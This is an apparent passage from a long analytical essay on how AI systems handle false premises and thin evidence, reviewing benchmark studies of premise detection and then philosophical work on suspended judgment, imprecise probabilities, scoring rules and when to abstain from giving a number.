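One encouraging result on false challenges comes from *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), which tested models in conversations about images. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 wrongly corrected a sound premise in at most about 0.1 percent of cases, and GPT-4o did so in under 1 percent. In these conversations, a model can check a premise against the picture, which is much easier than checking a claim about cancer treatment. I read this as showing that strong models don't dispute premises indiscriminately when they have the evidence.

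### Which false premises get through

Models are less likely to reject a false premise when it is plausible. Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 German prompts that each falsely assumed a politician had done something at a rival party's conference, such as giving a speech or performing a magic show. They put each prompt to three models three times and had people classify the replies. GPT-4o rejected the false premise in 84 percent of cases and Llama 3 8B in 16 percent, while Mistral 7B almost never did. GPT-4o rejected 94 percent of the unlikely activities but only 74 percent of the likely ones. It also did worse when the two parties were politically close, rejecting 70 percent of premises that paired the centre-left SPD with the left-wing Die Linke, against 91 percent for Die Linke and the right-wing AfD.

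This suggests that GPT-4o relied partly on how odd a premise sounded. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) found a similar pattern in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which detected self-contradictory premises more easily than false but plausible ones. The pattern held when the prompt warned that the question might contain errors. A benchmark full of absurd premises will therefore overstate a model's safety.

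Whether a model catches a falsehood also depends on how the question introduces it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts, presenting a false version of each in five ways. When the question presupposed the falsehood, the model made 18 errors. In the other four framings, it made between one and four. The model evidently had most of the facts but didn't use them unless the question drew attention to the claim.

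In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) varied how firmly the user seemed to believe a claim. They took about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and wrote five requests for each, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims overall and 37 to 70 percent in the most forceful version. Turning reasoning on raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. Some users who demand an article may want a persuasive piece whatever the facts are, but the models' performance began to decline with milder wording.

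A question can contain a false premise about quantity by asking for more items than exist. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) included 1,084 such requests, such as one for two continents whose names contain the letter "v", when no continent's English name does. The prompt told models to write "no response" if they couldn't answer, but GPT-4 still supplied a list 39 percent of the time, and the 14 models ranged from 33 to 99 percent. Larger models weren't consistently better. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 50 percent of these requests, and the 70-billion-parameter version answered 80 percent.

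These models are old, but one comparison is still useful. Ravichander and colleagues also asked about supposedly famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and GPT-4 rejected essentially all of these questions. A model can be excellent at spotting one kind of false premise and poor at spotting another, so a single "false premise score" does little to predict how it will handle requests for numbers.

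### Premises that supply the missing number

Models are especially likely to accept a false premise when it supplies exactly what they need to finish a calculation. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added a question with one invented detail to school maths problems. In one problem, Jones has 14 items and the text gives no prices. When the question said "given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question said that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42.

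The problem supports neither the birthplace nor the price. The only relevant difference is that the model can calculate with the price. Madiraju made 150 such comparisons with a character from the problem and 150 with a stranger, on four models of roughly 2 to 26 billion parameters. The models responded that the question was unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could calculate with the detail. For details about a character in the problem, the rate fell from 85 to 55 percent in the smallest model and from 91 to 79 percent in the largest.

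Madiraju cautions that the main experiment never told the models to reject details that appeared only in the question, and that these details were unsupported but not shown to be false. A person who says that the items cost $3 may be stipulating a price, in which case 42 is the right answer. Accepting the price is the accommodation that Lewis described, so not all of these answers should be counted as failures.

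Some models also attributed the invented detail to their source, writing that "the passage states" something it did not. In a separate test, Madiraju deleted one intermediate number from worked solutions or replaced it with a wrong one, which the model could have checked against the problem. Gemma-4-E2B still reached the correct answer 98 percent of the time when a late number was deleted, but only 35 percent of the time when a late number was wrong. Across all positions, it flagged the wrong number in only 34 percent of cases. The model could evidently work out the missing number, but it usually didn't when it was given a wrong one.

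A model may calculate with a made-up price from a search result or another program just as it would with one stipulated by the user, even though only the user is entitled to stipulate a price. This is a serious problem for systems that combine information from several places.

Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before replying, and the model did worse. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61 to 39 percent, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30 to 5 percent. This was one prompt on one small model, so better wording or a better model might well succeed.

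A second model used to check the first may miss its errors. Madiraju asked each model to judge whether a worked solution's answer followed. The judges passed 78 to 99 percent of solutions that were missing a required step. That is defensible if a reader can fill in the step, but the judges were also lenient with invented facts. Only the 26-billion-parameter judge clearly distinguished missing steps from invented facts, and it still flagged just 29 percent of solutions containing an invented fact.

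### Larger and more recent models

Much of the detailed evidence, including everything Wagner and Madiraju found and the Minerva result, comes from small open models. Probing requires access to a model's hidden state, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not provide for their main products, so outsiders cannot repeat the most promising experiment on those products. Wagner explicitly leaves open whether larger models assess premises better when asked.

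In tests, commercial systems detect false premises better, but they still make many errors. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with web search on the news in February 2026. Four leading models answered 88 to 96 percent of ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added one subtle false detail to each question, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 percent.

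In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false premises but chose the right final answer only 55 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78 percent and was right 46 percent of the time. Grok 4 flagged only 59 percent but had the highest accuracy, 70 percent, because its searches often found the correct facts. GPT-5 was right 19 percent of the time.

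A model's reasoning can identify a false premise even when its final answer is bad. Sathyanathan and colleagues saw something similar when they read 240 responses in which two open reasoning models had supported false claims. In 57 percent of them, the reasoning contained some doubt. A builder who only checks whether the reasoning identifies the problem will overestimate how often users are protected.

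Anthropic reports figures in the same range. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card the company published in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80 percent of the time on a test that had recently been made harder, compared with 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. In *RPCBench* (2026), 11 models detected on average only 52 percent of flawed premises in requests for recommendations. Detection was the main weakness, since a model that detected a flaw could usually locate it and choose a reasonable response.

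Training seems to matter at least as much as size. Arena concludes this from BullshitBench, where Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models were far ahead of every other company's. Most of the models in these studies have successors, which I expect to do better. But some of the best models of early 2026 failed around 20 percent of the time, which is too often for a builder to assume that the problem has gone away.

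### What a builder can do with access to the model's internals

A builder who runs an open model can train a probe without much hardware. Wagner ran all the experiments on one laptop, and scoring 1,000 questions took 15 to 30 minutes on the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The training questions should come from the product's real users, with sound and false-premise questions drawn from the same source. A classifier trained on the words alone is a useful check. If it does nearly as well as the probe, the probe may only have learned the vocabulary.

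At the accuracy Wagner found, a probe is better used to choose which questions to check further than to block questions. If it flags a question wrongly, the system runs an unnecessary check, and the user may still get an answer.

The builder should also set separate limits for answering unanswerable questions and for giving wrong answers. Wagner used one threshold for the probe's score and another for answer confidence. With these thresholds, the system had to answer at most 15 percent of unanswerable questions and at most 50 percent of the questions it would get wrong. Confidence alone can meet the first limit only by discarding many good answers, and the probe alone does little to prevent wrong answers to answerable questions.

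Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions and checked them on another, which guards against thresholds that fit the first set by luck, but the samples were small. Llama 3.1 8B answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions in the checking set, which gives 95 percent confidence only that its true rate of answering such questions is below about 7 percent. The advantage of two thresholds reported earlier rests on 16 correct answers, of which they kept 12 instead of 5. A single score that combined both signals kept 13. The limit on wrong answers was also very loose, and no model passed with a stricter one.

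With two thresholds, the system may not keep the most answers, but the builder can see what is going wrong. If the system answers too many questions wrongly, better documents or a stronger model may help. If it answers too many void questions, more knowledge about the subject may not help unless the system also checks the premise.

### What a builder can do without that access

Most builders use a model through a company's interface and see only its output. They can still ask the same question several times and withhold the answer if the replies differ. Pandey and colleagues tested this on Apple's on-device model with five samples per question. In this test of 76 questions, the share of false-premise questions answered confidently fell from 75 percent to 3 percent. An invented fact tends to change from one attempt to the next, even when the model's stated confidence is 99 percent each time.

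Without sampling, the model gave 44 correct answers and 59 confident wrong ones on 103 ordinary factual questions. With sampling, it answered only 29 of the questions, 24 of them correctly. This avoided nearly all of its mistakes, but it also lost almost half of the correct answers and took five times as much work. A more accurate model should give consistent answers more often and so lose fewer correct ones.

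Sampling can also miss a false premise that the model accepts every time. A model that accepts a price of $3 for 14 items will get 42 in every sample, so agreement among its answers wouldn't confirm the price. It may repeat popular misconceptions just as consistently. For calculations, a builder can have ordinary software list every figure the model used and look for each one in the approved sources. The software would find that the $3 came only from the question, and the system could then treat it as the user's stipulation or as an unsupported claim, depending on the product.

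For other questions, the builder can have the model extract each premise and rephrase it as a neutral question, such as "Did the chief executive resign?" The Minerva result suggests that this helps the model use knowledge that it doesn't use when given the original wording. The fact-checker in Wang and colleagues' tests had to choose between true and false, which is risky when evidence is missing. A builder could add "not found" as a third result and have the system challenge the user only when a source contradicts the premise. This should reduce challenges to true premises, but it would also let through some false premises that no source mentions.

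Whichever method builders choose, they need to test it on both sound and false-premise questions, in roughly the proportions that their users ask them. Testing only on sound questions would have given a misleading picture of Apple's model in its original form, which wrongly declined only 0.7 percent of 150 sound questions but also answered most of the false-premise ones.

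## Thin evidence: suspending judgment, saying 50 percent, or giving a range

A system can have almost no evidence for answering a question even when the question's premises are sound. For example, a website may exist and its credibility may be reasonable to rate, but the only trace of it is one archived page. The system could suspend judgment, give a range, or give a number near the middle of the scale. Many people consider 50 percent the modest answer to a yes-or-no question because it favours neither side, and for some questions they are right.

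### What a bare 50 percent leaves out

A laboratory has tested one coin and found it fair. A second coin comes from a joke shop and could be biased towards heads or tails by any amount. Someone with no reason to expect bias in one direction more than the other would give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss of either coin.

Then each coin lands heads ten times in a row. The probability of heads stays at 0.5 for the fair coin. For the joke-shop coin it rises, by an amount that depends on which biases seemed likely beforehand. The simplest assumption is a *uniform prior*, which treats every chance of heads b between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A coin with chance b lands heads ten times in a row with probability b¹⁰, so high values of b now get more weight. The new probability of heads is the average of b weighted by b¹⁰, which is the integral of b¹¹ divided by the integral of b¹⁰, or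 (1/12) ÷ (1/11) = 11/12, about 0.92.

A user who heard only "50 percent" for each coin could not have known which figure new evidence would change. Giving more numbers can convey the difference. Even before any tosses, the chance of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin but 1/3 for the joke-shop coin with a uniform prior.

The uniform prior is itself an assumption, though, and others are just as symmetrical.

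| Prior for the joke-shop coin | Heads on the first toss | Heads after ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Probably close to fair (beta distribution, both parameters 50) | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Every bias equally likely | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Probably very biased one way or the other (beta distribution, both parameters 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Nothing the user knows about the joke shop picks out one row.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory example shows that even an initial probability of 0.5 can be arbitrary. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre. If all lengths up to 2 centimetres are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube that size has a volume of at most 1 cubic centimetre, and the largest cube has a volume of 8, so if all volumes are equally likely, the answer is 1/8. If all face areas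 are equally likely, it is 1/4. All three answers are for the same event, and each comes from spreading probability evenly over the possibilities.

The problem with the cubes also arises with travel times. If a system knows only that a 60-kilometre trip takes between one and three hours, spreading probability evenly over the times gives a 50 percent chance of arriving within two hours, but spreading it evenly over the speeds, from 20 to 60 kilometres an hour, gives 75 percent.

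Thin evidence sometimes does support an answer of 50 percent. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives the example of whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Nobody has counted, but odd and even numbers alternate and nothing favours either, so a figure very near 50 percent is right. Elga contrasts this with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, where the question is how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. There are no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to reason from, so a system that said 50 percent here would be making the number up.

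### Suspending judgment as an attitude

Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argued that suspending judgment takes more than having no belief either way. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgment about it.

Thinking about a question without forming a belief isn't enough to suspend judgment on it. Friedman asks readers whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One reader sees that he has no evidence and suspends judgment. Another starts to think about it, but the plumber calls him over and he forgets the question. Neither reader has a belief about the trial, but only the first has suspended judgment. Friedman concludes that suspending judgment requires an attitude that represents one's own indecision.

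An AI system may omit a credibility score because it searched and found too little evidence, or because the search timed out. The missing score gives the user information about the evidence only in the first case.

Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, added that suspended judgment is an attitude toward a question. People suspend judgment about *whether* it will rain or *who* broke the vase, not *that* it will rain. Friedman also argued that a person suspends judgment on a question exactly when they are inquiring into it. A person counts as inquiring if the question is still on their agenda and they are alert to information that bears on it, even if they are not actively gathering evidence.

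### Why a middling number is something else

On a rival view, suspending judgment means having a middling credence, between 0.2 and 0.8, for example. Friedman's best-known argument against this view uses a group of unrelated claims. Someone with no evidence about any of ten such claims may suspend judgment on each. They also have no evidence about whether all ten are true, so it seems they may suspend judgment on that too. But if each claim has a probability of 0.5 and they are independent, the probability that all ten are true is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, and the probability that at least one is true is 1023/1024. Neither number is middling, and widening the range only increases the number of claims needed to fall outside it.

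A defender of the credence view can accept the 1/1024, since we should also be nearly certain that ten strangers who each toss a fair coin won't all get heads. But with coins, we know that the chance of heads is 50 percent and that one toss doesn't affect another. With ten obscure claims, both the 50 percent and the independence are guesses. A program that fills in ten unknown inputs with 50 percent and multiplies them would report a probability of about 0.1 percent, which looks like a strong finding but is based only on those guesses.

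Del Rio (2022), in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, accepts Friedman's argument and works out the problems that would follow from keeping the credence view anyway. Suspension would have to cover every credence strictly between 0 and 1, which leaves only 1 for belief. But someone who knows that a raffle has a million tickets and one winner should give a credence of 0.999999 to the claim that a particular ticket will lose. It seems reasonable to believe this claim, yet on this view they would be suspending judgment about it. The standard rule for updating on evidence also never lowers a credence of 1, so nobody could rationally move from belief to suspension.

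Friedman also argued against even the wide view. A table could have uncountably many exact lengths, so most of them must get a credence of zero, yet a person with no evidence about the table may suspend judgment about each. Del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, replies that these credences are zero because credences must fit together, not because of the evidence. Someone who knows that there are uncountably many possibilities also knows much more than someone holding a mystery ticket who can't tell whether it is for a lottery. Del Rio rejects this argument but agrees with its conclusion.

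The philosopher Scott Sturgeon has proposed that to suspend judgment is to have a wide enough range of confidence. Friedman (2022), in *Committed Neutrality in the Rational Mind*, turns this into a test. The width of the range must be greater than both its lower end and the distance from its upper end to 100 percent. A range of 10 to 80 percent passes because its width, 70 points, is greater than both 10 and 20, while a range of 40 to 60 percent fails because its width is only 20 points and both distances are 40.

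Sturgeon's test counts someone as suspending judgment only if their credence covers a range. Friedman objects that nobody could then suspend judgment on how a fair coin will land, because the credence is exactly 0.5. That is an odd result for the ordinary idea of being undecided, but the test is still useful for deciding when an AI system should withhold a probability. "50 percent" is a complete answer to a question about a fair coin, so the system has no reason to withhold it. Doubt about the probability itself can justify withholding it, but being undecided about the outcome is not enough.

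Giving ranges does not solve the problem of the ten claims. If each has a range of 10 to 80 percent, the range for all ten being true runs from almost zero to 0.8¹⁰, about 11 percent. Del Rio argues that ranges have to stretch from 0 to 100 percent to avoid this, and that such an account rules out comparisons of confidence that people can plainly make. For example, most people with no idea about any of the ten claims would still be surer that at least one is true than that all of them are.

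### What suspending judgment requires

Friedman points out that thin evidence is a reason not to believe, but that suspending judgment is more than not believing and so needs its own reason. She finds that reason in inquiry. Raleigh, in *Suspending is Believing*, gives a simpler answer, that to suspend judgment is to believe that one cannot yet tell, given one's evidence. Evidence can make that belief more or less justified, as it can any other. Raleigh allows that a person may be unable to tell because they lack facts, time to read the documents, or the expertise to interpret them.

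In *Friedman on suspended judgment*, Masny (2018) also doubts that suspending judgment and inquiring always go together, and tentatively proposes three conditions for suspending judgment on a claim: the person neither believes nor disbelieves it, believes that they neither believe nor disbelieve it, and intends to reach a judgment about it.

Most people would say that they suspend judgment about whether Julius Caesar ate figs on his tenth birthday, and most have no intention of finding out. This is easy to explain on Raleigh's account but not on Masny's. Friedman could say that they would still take notice if a reliable record turned up, which is a very minimal kind of inquiry. Raleigh's account is also the easiest to apply to an AI system, because a reviewer can check the claim "The evidence does not settle this" against the documents the system had, whereas it is hard to establish what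 a language model intends.

A system can therefore be wrong to suspend judgment. If its search results include an expert rating of a website, and the system replies that nobody can tell how credible experts think the site is, it has made a false statement about its evidence.

Rosa argues in *Logical principles of agnosticism* that logical entailments also limit the questions on which a person can properly be agnostic. If a system states that a site launched in 1998, it should not suspend judgment on whether the site launched before 2010. Rosa's *Rational requirements for suspended judgment* (2021) compares two methods of deriving such rules, one from probabilities and one from the logic of belief. Both face strong objections, but they share core requirements that a person can accept without choosing between the two methods.

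Someone can withhold a judgment without being neutral, like the cautious adviser who is 80 percent sure of an answer. Flamini (2024), in *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance*, describes a detective who is convinced that a politician committed a murder, partly because she hates him. She decides not to use either his guilt or his innocence as a premise while she investigates. Flamini calls this suspending *acceptance*, which she can do while still believing he is guilty. The idea can also apply to an AI system, whether or not the system has beliefs.

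Flamini also notes that someone can suspend judgment on a question with many possible answers and still rule some of them out. Someone may not know Jupiter's position among the planets but still be sure that it isn't third. Similarly, a system may have too little evidence to choose between a 3 and a 6 for a website but enough to exclude a 9.

### Giving a range of probabilities

An *imprecise credence* applies this idea to probabilities. Elga quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who argues that when evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, a person should keep every assignment of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. In the toothpaste example, that might mean a range of 10 to 80 percent. Joyce thinks even someone with unlimited computing power would have no grounds, on the same evidence, for choosing 54 percent over 53.

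The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that the usual way to update a range on new evidence is to update each probability assignment in the underlying set separately. For the joke-shop coin, the set could contain every prior that counts for as much as two earlier tosses, however they are divided between heads and tails. The probability of heads on the first toss then ranges from 0 to 1. After ten heads it ranges from 10/12 to 1, and after a hundred, from 100/102 to 1.

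How much a range narrows with evidence depends on which priors are in the set. Ten heads will narrow it considerably if each prior counts for as much as two earlier coin tosses, but will leave it at practically 0 to 1 if the set also contains priors that count for as much as a million. Someone has to decide which priors to admit, so a range replaces one arbitrary choice with another that is usually less misleading.

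Elga's objection concerns action and uses two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens. Elga offers the bets one after the other to someone who knows that both are coming and whose opinion of H stays the same.

With a single probability p for H, the expected gain is 15 − 25p from Bet A and 25p − 10 from Bet B. The first is positive whenever p is below 0.6 and the second whenever p is above 0.4, so at least one bet always has a positive expected gain. With a range of 10 to 80 percent, Bet A's expected gain runs from −$5 to $12.50 and Bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. Either bet might be bad, so it seems permissible to decline each in turn, even though taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

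A rule that people must act on the midpoint of their range, here 45 percent, could prevent this. Elga replies that the midpoint rule defeats the purpose of having a range. Under the rule, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45. If the evidence can't support a probability of exactly 45 percent, it doesn't seem to support that exact price either.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that Elga assumes too much about how rational people handle a series of choices, and that someone with imprecise credences can choose reasonably. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga has not established his conclusion. One reply to Elga is to choose a plan for both bets at the start. Taking both beats declining both on every probability in the range, so a sensible planner rules out declining both. The drawback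 is that whether to take Bet B then depends on whether the planner took Bet A, although nothing about the weather has changed.

Elga's argument is about people who act on their own probabilities, so it applies to an AI agent that trades shares or orders supplies. It is much weaker against a system that only reports to a user, because the user makes the decision and can use whatever else they know.

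The philosopher Roger White raised a different objection in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). In his example, you have no idea whether some claim is true, but a friend knows. The friend paints over both faces of a fair coin, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. The friend tosses the coin in front of you, and it lands with the claim facing up.

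Before you looked, your probability for heads was 0.5. Now you know that the coin landed heads exactly if the claim is true, so heads must have the same probability as the claim. On any prior q for the claim, the probability of heads becomes 0.5q ÷ (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)), which equals q. If your range for the claim was 0 to 1, your range for heads is now 0 to 1 too. Philosophers call this *dilation*. It would also have happened if the denial had landed face up, so you knew before looking that you would end up with no opinion about how a coin you know is fair has landed, which White thinks is absurd.

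Defenders of imprecise credences accept the result and explain that the friend linked the coin to the claim, so someone who knows nothing about the claim has learned that heads now depends on it. The encyclopedia adds that a range only summarizes a set of probabilities and leaves information out. In White's example, every member of the set gives heads and the claim the same probability, but two separate ranges of 0 to 1 do not show this. A system that reports ranges should therefore say when two uncertain figures depend on the same unknown.

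### The trouble with scoring a range

Some scoring rules reward forecasters for honestly reporting a single probability. One is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating their true probability. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, showed that no rule that scores each forecast with a single number can be strictly proper for ranges.

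Suppose, for example, that the penalty for a range is the square of its lower end if the event doesn't happen, and the square of the distance from its upper end to 1 if it does. Then "0 to 100 percent" gets no penalty whatever the outcome, so everyone should give that range. The obvious fix is to penalize width too.

Suppose a scoring rule penalizes a range by 0.25 times its width. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gets a total penalty of 0.25 for saying exactly 50 percent, but an expected penalty of only 0.19 for saying "25 to 75 percent", so they do better by pretending to be unsure. Raising the width penalty to 0.5 times the width rewards false precision instead. A cautious forecaster whose honest range is 10 to 80 percent, and who wants to limit the worst expected penalty, then does best by saying exactly 50 percent. Seidenfeld and colleagues' theorem means that a cleverer formula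 of this type won't solve the problem. They did find workable scoring rules for forecasters who follow certain cautious decision rules, but those scoring rules don't reduce the score to one ordinary number.

Joyce holds that accuracy makes credences rational and that credences should often be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a version of the theorem to argue that these views cannot both be right. Researchers are still looking for ways around the theorem. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) traces the impossibility results to the forecaster's own lack of knowledge and tries to design suitable scoring rules despite them.

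For people who build AI systems, the most practical objection to ranges is that they are harder to score than single probabilities. A developer can train a model towards honest probabilities by scoring them, but a model trained on whatever score the developer chooses for ranges may learn to report ones that are too wide or too narrow.

### How machine abstention compares with suspension

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) compares philosophers' accounts of suspending judgment with machine learning systems that can decline to answer. One of its running examples is a classifier that names the breed of a dog in a photograph. The classifier may abstain because the dog has features of both a husky and a retriever, which Schuster calls *ambiguity* abstention. It may also abstain because the photograph, such as one of a cat, is unlike anything in its training data, which Schuster calls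 *outlier* abstention.

Schuster matches ambiguous cases and outliers to two ways of justifying suspension. The system suspends judgment in an ambiguous case because it has no adequate reason for any one answer, whereas the strangeness of an outlier is a reason to abstain. The match is rough. One of Schuster's outliers is a photo of a dog in snow, given to a system that has only seen dogs in summer. The dog has a breed, and the system just lacks relevant evidence. Schuster also says there is a positive reason to suspend judgment about a cup on the border between blue and green, but for a classifier that would be an ordinary ambiguous case.

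The other comparison is between attached and merged designs. In an *attached* system, a separate component decides whether to abstain, either by screening the input first or by checking the confidence of the answer afterwards. In a *merged* system, abstaining is an extra output that the model learns along with the others. Developers can train a merged system either on examples labelled "abstain" or with the original labels and a smaller penalty for abstaining than for a wrong answer.

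Schuster argues that attached systems do not suspend judgment. The classifier has already answered "husky" before the confidence check runs, and the check addresses a different question, whether that answer is certain enough. Merged systems respond to the original question, so a table in the paper lists them as qualifying for suspension of judgment, with no exception for those trained on "abstain" labels.

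Schuster is more doubtful in the text about merged systems trained with abstention labels, because labelling turns abstention into one more defined answer, like "husky" or "retriever", when suspension was supposed to mean choosing none of them. Schuster cites Ferrari and Incurvati (2021), who distinguish varieties of agnosticism and similarly note that choosing "indeterminate" arguably isn't suspension once it is on the list of answers. The table's unqualified "yes" is therefore secure only for merged systems trained without such labels.

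Schuster thinks merged systems can also give better explanations for abstaining. Thulasidasan and colleagues scrambled the labels of a tenth of the training images and added a smudge to each one. The classifier learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map showed that it was relying on the smudge. An attached system can usually report only that its confidence was below the threshold.

These findings cover only systems that choose from a finite list. Schuster excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and systems that predict quantities on a continuous scale. A finite list could include every score out of ten, but not every possible probability or dose. By analogy, the probes and repeated sampling tested by Wagner and by Pandey and colleagues are attached methods, while a model that has learned to write "I can't tell from this" is closer to a merged one. A builder may still prefer an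 attached method, because changing a threshold doesn't require retraining the model. A system that suspends judgment in a humanlike way may still abstain on the wrong questions.

### The case for always giving a number

The best argument against withholding probabilities is that people have to decide anyway. On de Finetti's view of probabilities as betting prices, even turning down a bet implies a judgment about the odds. If every choice implies a probability, a system that withholds its estimate leaves the user to form one with less help.

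A listener who gets no number will tend to infer a likelihood, and might take "I can't say" to mean 50 percent or "probably not". Stated numbers also let people check a forecaster's accuracy. If a forecaster says "70 percent" about a hundred events, people can count whether roughly 70 of them happened, which they can't do if the forecaster only says "it's hard to know".

The complaint about false precision may be overstated. A reader commenting on Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* concedes that 0.50496847 is a silly probability for rain, but points out that it is almost exactly as accurate as 0.5 and that hardly any decision would depend on the difference.

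The argument from decisions is strong for whoever decides, but it doesn't show that an adviser must give one number. For many decisions, the same choice is best across a whole range of probabilities. If carrying an umbrella is worth the trouble whenever the chance of rain is above 5 percent, a range of 10 to 80 percent is enough to decide. If the range falls on both sides of the point where the best choice changes, the user learns that the evidence doesn't settle the decision and that more information would be useful, which a single estimate of 45 percent wouldn't show.

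This dispute matters most for people who try to weigh the distant effects of their actions. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that the case for determinate beliefs is uncompelling, and that if our estimates are severely indeterminate, we may have no reason to think most interventions good or bad for the far future. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post that shares its title with Elga's paper, sides with Elga and therefore sets that worry aside.

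When an AI system says only "I can't say", listeners may supply their own figure. A range with a reason leaves them less to guess, and is harder to misread than 50 percent with no explanation.

Scoring is the most persuasive of the three considerations, since ranges are harder to score. But it favours numbers only on questions that get resolved, and only when there are enough of those questions. It also does little to discourage uninformative numbers. A forecaster who says 50 percent to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25 every time and can still be perfectly calibrated, like the system that always said 60 percent.

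### Probabilities of extinction from AI

In July 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay arguing that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can base their estimates on similar past cases, they argued, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics to help estimate the risk from asteroids, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves the judgment of forecasters, and they argued that skill at forecasting elections and other short-term events doesn't show skill at forecasting something unprecedented.

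Forecasters disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, gave 0.38 percent. AI has progressed a lot since then, so these figures are of little use as current estimates, but they are a good test of the case for always giving a number.

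Scoring the forecasts doesn't help much here. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score them, and if it didn't, that one outcome would barely separate the two groups. There aren't a hundred comparable, independent risks to test the forecasts on. If there were, and none led to catastrophe, the result would begin to count against the 3 percent figure, which gives that outcome only a 5 percent chance, compared with 68 percent under the lower figure.

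The argument from decisions is much stronger. Governments have to choose whether to restrict AI development, even if they refuse to use a number. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible when such policies exist, but otherwise it favours the low estimates, because it rules out any measure that would be worthwhile only if the risk were substantial. Someone who thinks the risk is 3 percent can fairly object that governments would then be treating it as small just because the number was called unreliable.

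A compromise number would not settle the disagreement. Suppose a measure is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1.5 percent. The ordinary average of 0.38 and 3 percent is 1.69 percent, so the measure would be worth it. The geometric average, which forecasters often use for small probabilities, is 1.07 percent, so it would not. As with the cubes, the answer depends on the choice of scale, which the evidence doesn't determine.

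Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no single figure deserves much weight, but that isn't a reason for policymakers to ignore the estimates. The spread shows that some well-informed people put the risk high enough to justify expensive precautions, while others put it lower. If a user asks an AI system for the probability, the system can report who estimated what and when, and explain why the estimates differ, but it has no good basis for adding its own figure.

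## Working out when a wrong number costs more than no number

A number may be wrong even when the question is sound and the evidence supports giving one. Whether the system should give it depends on how bad an error would be compared with no answer. The comparison takes a few lines of algebra and works differently for facts, ratings and probabilities.

### Answers that are right or wrong

Some numbers, such as the year of a treaty, are either right or wrong. Suppose a system gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If its answer is correct with probability p, its expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p). This is higher than the score for abstaining when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so the system should answer only above that threshold.

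A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 75 percent. A penalty of 1 gives 50 percent, 9 gives 90 percent, and 99 gives 99 percent. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. The penalty, L, is also the number of correct answers needed to make up for one wrong one, and thinking of it this way is often the easiest way to choose it. For a dog's dose, a penalty of 3 is probably too low, because few owners would accept one wrong dose in return for three right ones.

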